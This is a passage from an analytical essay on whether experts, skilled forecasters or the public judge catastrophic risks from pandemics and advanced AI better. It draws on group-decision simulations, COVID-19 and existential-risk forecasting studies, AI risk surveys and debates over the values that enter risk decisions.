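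Group members get their evidence from sources, such as newspapers or measuring instruments. The sources are independent of one another, and each has a reliability, the probability that its evidence supports the correct option. Each person consults five sources and believes whichever option most of them support. A person's expertise is the probability that this belief is correct.

Duijf compared two kinds of nine-member team. The expert team contained the people most likely to be right, and the diverse team contained people whose sources overlapped as little as possible. There were either 13 or 17 sources, with an average reliability between 55% and 75%. The teams deliberated in three ways:

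- Members shared only their opinions, and the majority opinion won.
- Members shared all their evidence, counted each piece once, and chose the option that most of it supported.
- Members shared all their evidence but counted a piece again whenever another member repeated it, much as real people tend to believe what they hear often.

The form of deliberation made little difference to which team won. Experts won when the average reliability was 55% or 60%, and diverse teams won when it was 70% or 75%. At 65%, experts won with 13 sources. With 17 sources, experts had a slight advantage if members shared only opinions, but the diverse team won if members pooled their evidence and counted each piece once.

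Two of Duijf's simpler examples show why. Both have 18 sources and teams of three people who consult three sources each. In the first, four sources are 90% reliable and the rest are no better than coin tosses. Between them, the experts consult only the four good sources, and if they pool their evidence and break ties at random, they are right 97% of the time. A diverse team that misses all four good sources is right only half the time. In the second, the four best sources are 60% reliable and the others 59%. The experts are then right 65% of the time, but a diverse team with nine sources is right 71% of the time, because five extra sources help more than one percentage point of reliability.

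The expert teams in the main simulations also gained little from having nine members. Any two experts disagreed at most a quarter of the time, and when members shared only their opinions, the team was never more than 1.7 percentage points more accurate than its best member. When teams counted evidence again each time a member repeated it, they counted each of the two best sources nine times.

Duijf's rough estimate, based on research into how people vote, is that ordinary voters are probably right less than 70% of the time. Experts win at those settings in the simulation, so Duijf recommends putting expertise before diversity when choosing small citizens' assemblies, at least if accuracy is all that matters. People may do worse on questions about viruses or AI, which would strengthen the case for experts. However, the simulation chooses its expert team by calculating everyone's true probability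 of being right, which a government cannot do. If a government chose nine confident people who all relied on the same poor sources, their sources would overlap, as the experts' do, but their answers would be less accurate.

### Known and unknown probabilities

One proposal is to leave risks to experts when the probabilities are known, as with house fires, whose frequency insurers can work out from past records. Mixed groups of experts and laypeople would handle risks with unknown probabilities. Holman and colleagues' results give the proposal some support. Diversity helped most on random landscapes, which they interpret as poorly understood problems, and experts became more valuable as understanding improved.

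However, knowing the probabilities doesn't amount to understanding the problem in their sense. Anyone can know the exact odds at roulette, but even an expert can't predict the winning number. Duijf's results also seem to suggest the opposite, since experts did best on the hardest questions, where sources were least reliable.

The models differ because Hong and Page's solvers can always tell whether an idea is an improvement, so bad ideas do no harm. In Duijf's model nobody can check the answer, and misleading evidence counts as much as good evidence. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group size, similarly concludes that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate. So the proposal should depend on whether people can recognise a good answer as well as whether they know the probabilities.

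For both pandemics and advanced AI, the probabilities of the most catastrophic outcomes are mostly unknown. Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents have happened often enough for specialists to learn from them, but no engineered virus has killed a large part of humanity. METR can measure how quickly AI models improve on well-specified tasks, but nobody can estimate from past cases how likely a much more capable system is to escape human control.

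Mixed groups seem most useful for finding ways an AI system or a virus experiment could go wrong and suggesting safeguards. Specialists can often test such suggestions, so a bad one wastes little time. Deciding whether the evidence shows that a system is safe enough to build is more like Duijf's problem, because the only conclusive check may be the catastrophe itself. Adding people with unreliable information could make that decision worse, though this favours experts only if their sources are more reliable. Crooked Timber's *Review Scott E Page The Difference* (2007) adds that risk-averse people may prefer less diversity, accepting worse average results for less variation.

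## How well experts and the public judge these risks

### Ignorance and shared bias

The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013) that most voters know little about politics because learning more would gain them almost nothing. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that an average American had about a one in 60 million chance of casting the decisive vote in the 2008 presidential election. With odds like that, a voter who spends fifty hours reading about virus research gets practically no influence over policy in return.

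An electorate can still choose correctly when most of its voters don't know the answer. Suppose that 10% of voters know the right answer to a yes-or-no question and the other 90% toss a coin. The right answer gets 10% + 45% = 55% of the vote, so in a large electorate it is almost certain to win. But if the uninformed voters favour the wrong answer by 60 to 40, the right one gets only 10% + 36% = 46%. The wrong answer wins once the uninformed voters favour it by about 56 to 44.

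The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters share biases about the economy. He used a 1996 survey in which 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists answered the same questions about the American economy. The public worried much more than the economists about foreign aid, jobs moving overseas and machines replacing workers, and the gaps remained after Caplan adjusted for income, job security and ideology. This is evidence of a shared bias only if the economists were right. If they were mistaken, Caplan's method would count correct answers from the public as errors.

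Klein and Porter (2025), in *Rethinking Citizen Competence*, review newer research, mostly on Americans, and conclude that it significantly undercuts the usual worries about voters. Some of the apparent ignorance came from the surveys. Gibson and Caldeira found that a long-running election study had marked wrong many answers about the Chief Justice that a fair reader would have accepted. *Reconsidering the Construct Validity of “Political Knowledge”* (2016) found that how much people seem to know about politics, compared with other subjects, depends heavily on which questions a researcher chooses. People who endorse a falsehood are also often unsure of it and give a different answer in a later survey, which suggests that many are guessing and that their errors may largely cancel out.

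Even errors that many people share may be correctable. People usually become more accurate when they see a correction, even one that contradicts their party. A well-known 2010 experiment found that some American conservatives believed falsehoods about the Iraq war more strongly after reading a correction, but Klein and Porter report that later experiments did not reproduce this effect.

All this concerns facts that people can look up. Klein and Porter want to know whether citizens are competent enough for democracy to work, for example whether they can blame the right politicians for bad results. A citizen can do that without being able to estimate how many people a new virus will infect.

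### Forecasts of politics and of COVID-19

Forecasts are a more direct test, since researchers can record them and compare them with what happens. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did little or no better than if they had given every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as extrapolating the recent trend. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly so happened, and more than a quarter of those they considered certain did not. Specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields who followed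 the news. However, the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates who had read short briefings, so some knowledge helped.

The best direct comparison for pandemics is *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021). In April 2020 the researchers asked 2,086 British laypeople and 140 British experts for four predictions about the end of that year. The experts, recruited through social media, included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, and some had more than one role. The table gives each group's median. The numerate laypeople are those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

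| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

The public's median forecast of infections was too low by a factor of about 25. In a sample this large, individual errors should mostly cancel, as they did with Galton's ox, so nearly all of that gap must be an error that people shared. Laypeople expected the disease to be much rarer and much deadlier than it was. The first mistake lowered their forecast of deaths and the second raised it, which may be why that forecast was not much worse than the experts'.

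Only the deaths were counted directly. Recchia and colleagues calculated the other three outcomes from fatality rates estimated that October by a team at Imperial College London, so on those questions they scored people against later expert work. On deaths, the experts' advantage was small compared with everyone's error. When error was measured as a proportion of the true figure, the experts' advantage over the numerate laypeople wasn't statistically significant.

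For each prediction, participants also gave a range that they were 75% sure would contain the answer. A person who judged their own uncertainty well would have captured about three of the four outcomes. The experts were overconfident, and the public was far more so. The experts captured 1.8 outcomes on average, numerate laypeople 0.7 and laypeople as a whole 0.5.

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, by contrast, experts overestimated deaths. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of published forecasts in which four of the seven best-case scenarios had more deaths than actually occurred. This is a reason not to assume that experts generally play down pandemics or that governments should adjust their figures upwards.

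These experts answered an informal survey without running their models, and they had little reason to be careful. Official advisers might do better, although Tetlock found that the experts governments and journalists consulted most were also the most overconfident. Practice and scrutiny seem to help. Weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right, judge their own uncertainty well. In a study of over 3,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts, whose superiors check their work, Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts tended to be too cautious.

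### Skilled forecasters as a third group

Some of the best forecasters are neither subject experts nor typical members of the public. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency began a four-year forecasting tournament on world events, and a team of online volunteers led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), Tetlock and Mellers grouped the top 2% of their volunteers, whom they named superforecasters, into teams. The superforecasters beat the agency's analysts. Tetlock concluded that their success depended less on expertise than on habits of thought, such as readiness to change their minds.

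Forecasting tournaments usually rank people by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities they gave and what happened, so lower is better. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of ordinary participants. Even the ordinary participants were volunteers who enjoyed forecasting, unlike most voters. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus, most of whom are not epidemiologists, seem to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. But the modellers came closer on the number of American deaths by the end of 2020. In May of that year they expected 256,000 and the Metaculus users expected 197,000, while the actual total was 379,705.

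The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared superforecasters' and experts' forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, roughly half from each group. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them with others from their own group. Each team of superforecasters then merged with a team of experts to debate the questions again, and everyone submitted final forecasts.

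The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9% and 1%. The groups differed most on AI, where the experts gave about a 3% chance of extinction and the superforecasters 0.38%.

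Participants barely changed their forecasts over four months of argument, although the organisers paid for persuasive reasoning. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the future. They think it makes more sense if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. Participants who gave a high probability to disaster from AI also tended to give high probabilities to disaster from pandemics and nuclear war, so general pessimism or optimism may have influenced their answers as much as knowledge of any one subject.

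The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is especially concerned with these risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. We can't assume that biologists or computer scientists in general would have given the same answers.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public did far worse, with a typical score that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the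 current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the experts 8.6%. Over four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred and the experts 24.6%. This is some evidence that the experts are also closer to the truth about the dangers of AI, since anyone who expects slow progress has less reason to expect a catastrophe. But the four benchmarks rose together, so they are more like one success than four, and the experts' optimism about technology made their forecasts worse elsewhere. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the experts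 had expected 0.6 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

### Is the public more worried about AI than the experts?

Surveys of AI experts usually ask for probabilities. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported their median estimate, a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

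*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They estimated that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no further precautions. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. Even with practical safeguards, they thought five risks had more than a 10% chance and all 24 had more than 5%.

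These figures look much more alarming than the tournament's, but the panel's threshold for a catastrophe was far lower. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count. We also can't simply add up the 24 probabilities. If the same events would cause all of these harms, the chance of at least one catastrophe might be little more than 21.5%, but if the risks were independent, it would be around 90%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their numbers summarise what experts believe and are not tested frequencies.

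Polls of the public mostly measure worry and policy preferences. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC survey in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a September Quinnipiac poll, discussed in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another September poll, in which most Americans feared AI models would harm people on their own initiative, but very few wanted to stop AI completely.

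The 73% and the researchers' 5% are not comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 5% or even a 1% chance of extinction has every reason to be very concerned. When researchers have asked both groups the same question, the public has been gloomier. In a 2025 report, Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. But that question covers jobs, schools and much else as well as catastrophe, and many of Pew's experts worked in the industry.

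Asking the public for probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In a survey that accompanied the persuasion tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. In the comments below the announcement, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less sensitive to the format, but nobody had checked. Expert answers can also depend on wording. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave an even chance that machines would outperform workers at every task by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116.

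Several heads of the leading AI companies have called for a slowdown in AI development, and much of the public now agrees with them. This doesn't show that the public has become a better judge of AI, because people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. One truck driver, for example, told the pollsters that his greatest worry was losing his job. Many people also learn about the dangers of AI from experts in the news, so their agreement adds no new evidence. Experts and the public can also both be wrong, as they were in the COVID-19 forecasts, when both groups expected far fewer deaths than Britain had.

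Expert forecasts of AI have also changed so much within a year that someone could have gone from agreeing with them to disagreeing. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Its members include Eli Lifland, whom Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a superforecaster ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND. In April 2025 the group published a scenario in which AI surpassed humans in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the following January that the group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034.

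The forecast dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. An update in August made only slight changes. On 10 November, the group said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Its members gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

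In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, and thinks people should have made many of these revisions months earlier. Some back-and-forth is normal even for a forecaster who uses all the available evidence, because no one can know in advance which way the next piece will point. But a legislature that had relied on the group's January forecast would have planned for about eight years, and by November it might have had little more than one left.

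### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

We trust weather forecasters because we have seen thousands of their forecasts succeed or fail. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) say that forecasting tournaments consistently produce better short- and medium-term predictions than individual experts do. They also note that for global catastrophes there is little or no such record to learn from.

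Waiting until 2100 would do little to show whether the superforecasters or the experts had the better estimate. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if humanity did not survive, and survival would be only weak evidence. The superforecasters gave survival a 99% chance and the experts gave it 94%, so surviving the century would multiply the odds that the superforecasters had the better estimate by 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05. Starting from even odds, we would have to observe humanity surviving about 58 such centuries, each independent of the others, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour.

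Ordinary forecasting tournaments barely test whether people can tell one small probability from another. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that never happens receives a Brier penalty of 0.01², or 0.0001. Someone who gives it 0.01% receives a penalty of 0.00000001. The first estimate is a hundred times higher, which would matter greatly to a government deciding whether to permit an experiment on a dangerous virus, but the difference in penalties is far too small to affect anyone's ranking.

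Short-range questions can even reward the wrong forecasting habits. The rule of predicting no change did well in the persuasion tournament partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. That rule works only until the first catastrophe, as does calling every virus experiment safe. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* adds that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems, since their designers make sure everyone will be able to agree on the answer.

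The results so far give no sign that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their views on long-term risks and found correlations that were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as likely to be alarmed as inaccurate ones. Short-range skill may still help in judging extinction risk, but these results mean we can't settle the argument by siding with the forecasters who have been most accurate so far.

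The tournament's organisers also measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, but predicting other people's forecasts, like agreeing with a majority, does not indicate accuracy when people share a mistake.

More research on today's AI systems may not bring the two sides together quickly either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI risk from hundreds of podcast interviews. On extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what would happen later and what would cause it, such as how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure, but rarely about current facts.

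Some of these predictions can be checked before a catastrophe would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried ones, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two sides looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. The next batch of questions from the persuasion tournament will also be answered in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters thought this 1% likely and the experts 9%.

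### What this means for the first two premises

Good evidence supports the premise that the public's numerical estimates on these questions are unreliable. People in a large British sample shared an enormous error about a real pandemic, educated Americans and others did badly on short-range forecasts, and the wording of a question could change estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. These people answered surveys alone, usually with little time or information, and the evidence about corrections suggests that they could do better with more of both. Their preferences may still be sound, since someone who is bad at estimating the chance of an AI disaster can be right to want the government to keep AI under control.

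The premise that a smaller, identifiable group is more reliable than the public is true of forecasts a few months or years ahead. We could choose that group by their past accuracy instead of their credentials. But two very different groups would then qualify, specialists and skilled amateurs, and they were equally accurate. For catastrophes without precedent, we have no record that would help us choose between them or show how much better than the public either group is.

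The choice between superforecasters and experts could decide policy. The person from earlier, who thinks a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as the benefits of AI are good, accepts a risk of up to 1%. If the tournament's figures for extinction from AI covered the whole risk, that person would go ahead on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% but stop on the experts' estimate of 3%. A legislature that promised to follow the best judges would still have to decide which group that was.

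## Which parts of a risk decision are technical

People who agree on the probability p of a disaster may weigh the benefit B and the loss L differently, as with the training run described earlier. This complicates the case for expert control, which assumes that decisions about catastrophic risks depend mainly on technical questions. By expected value, a project is worth starting only if the odds of disaster, p/(1 − p), are below B/L. If p is 1%, someone who counts the loss as 50 times the benefit would start the project, but someone who counts it as 1,000 times the benefit would not.

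The first person stops at a risk of about 2% and the second at about 0.1%. When p is outside that range, the technical estimate is enough to settle the decision, and the premise is true. Both people would stop at the 3% chance of extinction from AI that experts gave in the persuasion tournament, but they would disagree about whether to stop at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Deciding by expected value is also a choice. A third person might agree that the odds are favourable and still refuse to stake everybody's life on them, just as many people would refuse to bet their house at favourable odds.

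### Who bears the loss

B and L are totals, so they don't show who gets the benefit and who suffers the loss. Suppose the loss to the world is 1,000 times the benefit, and a company would collect a tenth of the benefit but bear a ten-thousandth of the loss. The company's loss would then equal its benefit. Out of self-interest it would accept a risk of up to 50%, while the world should accept no more than about 0.1%.

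Whether people have consented to a risk also matters. A mountaineer has accepted the danger of climbing, but someone who lives near a virus laboratory may never have heard of the danger it poses. The law professor Mark Geistfeld, writing in the New York University Law Review, argues that when people impose risks on others without consent, the potential victims' safety deserves more weight than the ordinary economic interests of the people creating the risk. Even a small extra weight can change a decision. If the person who counted the loss as 50 times the benefit doubles that figure because the victims never agreed, the 1% risk becomes just too high.

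The interests of future people can change the answer far more. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) quotes a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still be born even if humanity never leaves Earth, over a million times the number alive today. Someone who gives each of those possible lives the same weight as a living person's will think extinction about a million times worse than someone who counts only the living does, and may reject risks that the other finds trivial. Counting future people may also increase the benefits, if the technology would help them or protect them from other dangers. Scientists can estimate how many people could live, but they cannot determine by experiment whether someone who never exists has lost anything.

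### Public fear as error and as value

If experts could measure the public's values, they might not need to ask the public to decide. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, tried something like this in 1969 by comparing deaths and benefits for activities such as mining, driving and air travel to find out what risks people had already accepted. He estimated that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, and that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them.

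Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. They found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones, though the involuntary curve had only three usable points. Doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by 8 under Starr's formula, but under theirs by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones. They called the factor of 1,000 speculative. They also noted that people had made these choices with imperfect information, so the records don't show what anyone would accept if they understood the risk.

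In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, a group of students, and 15 professional risk assessors to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Both lay groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the same laypeople estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. Their rankings also reflected how bad they thought a disaster could be. Slovic found that people judge a risk to be greater when they dread it, cannot control it, or think it threatens many people at once or future generations. The experts' rankings followed expected deaths much more closely.

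In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for keeping such fears out of regulation. He argued that mental shortcuts, such as judging a danger by how easily one can picture it, inflate people's fears. He wanted experts, protected from political pressure, to regulate risks by cost-benefit analysis. Yielding to fear can lead to more deaths. If the same money would prevent ten deaths from a dreaded hazard or fifty from a familiar one, a regulator who spends it on the dreaded hazard lets forty more people die.

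Kahan, Slovic, Braman and Gastil (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that many of these fears express values. They described "cultural cognition", the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's view of how society should be. They argued that experts who replace public fears with a cost-benefit calculation correct some factual errors but also detach the law from the kind of society people want. They conceded that this detachment might be the best defence of Sunstein's plan, because it could keep the law out of bitter contests over whose culture it endorses.

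Sunstein answered that officials should respect people's values but that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". He is right to distinguish the two. A regulator need not plan for a nuclear power station exploding like an atomic bomb, because that cannot happen, even if some people believe it can. But the view that a thousand deaths in one day are worse than a thousand spread over a year is a value judgement, not a factual mistake.

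Sunstein also argued that cultural cognition is mostly careless thinking about facts. If so, careful thinkers should agree with one another more. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), however, Dan Kahan reports several studies in which the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most polarised about climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. This is good evidence against blaming mental shortcuts, but the resulting beliefs are still about facts, not values. Whether concealed handguns lead to more deaths is a question of fact, and at least one side is wrong about it, even though both include careful thinkers.

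The finding is also a problem for expert control, because it suggests that skill at reasoning doesn't stop people from fitting the evidence to their worldview. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that worldviews pervade expert assessments of risk too. Protecting regulators from politicians would not reduce the influence of the regulators' own worldviews.

### How much evidence is enough

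Values also enter when a scientist decides whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim. Philosophers call the danger of deciding wrongly "inductive risk." Richard Rudner made the classic argument for this role of values in 1953, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence sufficient, and how much is sufficient depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more certainty before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

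Such a judgement can pass for a technical one when it is part of a routine statistical convention. Suppose a company tests whether an AI model helps novices to make a dangerous virus, and reports a danger only if the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test will then raise a false alarm for a harmless model 5% of the time. If the trial is so small that it misses a real danger half the time, the company has accepted a chance of missing a danger ten times as high as its chance of a false alarm, although missing the danger would be far worse. A larger trial would miss fewer real dangers, but somebody must still decide how large it should be.

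Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Isaac Levi added that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act, and that only decisions about action need value judgements. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's defenders have not refuted either objection.

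Jeffrey's advice is useful to a legislature, whatever philosophers conclude about belief. A panel that reports a 3% chance of disaster lets elected politicians decide whether that is too high, instead of deciding for them by just reporting "safe". But scientists often have to make smaller judgements before they can calculate a probability. The philosopher Heather Douglas gives the example of a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which separate groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. Researchers can publish both counts, but a large study involves too many such choices to report a separate result for every combination.

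### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and politicians, officials and experts find the means. This would give citizens an equal say in those choices without requiring them to understand subjects such as virology. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), Starr similarly held that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk.

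The economist Robin Hanson would divide the work differently, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. Some bets would pay according to future welfare if the policy went ahead, and others if it did not. Organisers would cancel bets whose condition was not met. If the prices implied higher welfare with the policy than without it, the government would have to adopt it. Nobody would need to pick the experts, since anyone who knew better than the market could profit by trading.

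This fails when a policy could cause extinction. Suppose a policy would raise the welfare measure from 100 to 110 if humanity survived, but had a 10% chance of killing everyone. Expected welfare would be 0.9 × 110 = 99, so the government should reject it. But a trader who bet on extinction could never spend the winnings. Traders would have little reason to take the 10% into account, so the price could stay near 110 and the policy would pass.

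Christiano's version doesn't need a market, but it does need aims precise enough for experts to act on, and "keep AI safe" is too vague. Citizens could set a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly probability of a catastrophe, and ask experts to keep below it. They would first have to define a catastrophe. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) asks whether the line should be 10,000 deaths, 100,000 or more, and warns that a developer might argue for a higher number to escape stricter rules. An official who chose the number would be setting part of the aim.

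Experts also have to say whether a project meets the threshold, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad range. If the range is 0.1% to 10% and citizens have set the limit at 1%, whoever picks a figure from the range makes the decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that thresholds inform decisions about AI but not determine them, partly because the estimates are so unreliable. That is sensible, but it leaves the people in charge with some of the discretion that a binding threshold would have removed.

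People care about means as well as ends. Two ways of controlling a pandemic might save the same number of lives, one by closing schools and the other by tracking everybody's phone. A virologist has no special authority on which is worse. Citizens may also change their aims when they learn the trade-offs. Somebody who wants "no risk from laboratories" might accept some risk after hearing which vaccines that aim would delay. So a single vote on aims at the start is not enough, and experts and citizens have to keep consulting each other.

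Khlaaf and Myers West complain that no such exchange has happened for AI. They say that AI companies and safety organisations have in effect set acceptable levels of risk themselves, because governments and the public have not agreed on any. Their argument mainly concerns military uses, but it also fits the training of new models in the United States, where each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

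### Whose idea of a ruined future

The word "existential" raises the same problem. To judge whether a risk short of extinction could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, we need some idea of what good ones are. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at Oxford and Cambridge, criticized their own field on this point in a paper first posted in December 2021. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, which values moving beyond human biology, with total utilitarianism, which seeks the most total well-being, and strong longtermism, which gives priority to effects on the far future in many decisions.

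The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe, for example, includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". Cremer and Kemp point out that this would cover a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress. They doubt that many people would put that in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. They also note that even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter in one survey were consequentialists, and only some of those are total utilitarians. If researchers use such a definition, their values help determine what counts as a risk before anyone estimates a probability.

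Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more neutrally, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He suggests making humanity safe first and then holding a "Long Reflection" on what to do with that potential. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell what threatens our potential until we have some idea of what it is. This is a serious difficulty for judgements about stagnation or a stable dictatorship, but much less so for extinction, which they accept nearly everyone wants to avoid.

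Defenders of the field can also argue that its main recommendations don't depend on unusual values. In 2023 Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people now alive, would already justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. At today's population, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected 80 million deaths. But values still affect how far to go, because someone who counts 10¹⁶ possible lives could justify sacrifices that someone who counts only the living would reject.

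Cremer and Kemp propose studying the likelihood of catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They admit that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, so they want researchers to state their assumptions and put policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They expect this to produce more accurate judgements, partly because of Hong and Page's theorem about diverse groups, but the theorem doesn't support a claim that strong. Their better argument is that citizens will bear the risks, which would be a reason to consult them even if the experts' estimates were perfect.

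## Whether knowing more gives a right to decide

Even if some experts judge catastrophic risks better than everyone else, and we can tell who they are, the argument for expert control still depends on its fourth premise, that greater reliability justifies decisive power when so much is at stake. This is a moral claim, so better forecasts cannot prove it. Extinction may be a special case, but whether it is one is easier to judge after looking at ordinary high-stakes decisions, such as those about wars, recessions and smaller epidemics.

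### The right to competent decisions

Jason Brennan, the defender of epistocracy, gives the premise some of its best support in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). In outline, the argument is:

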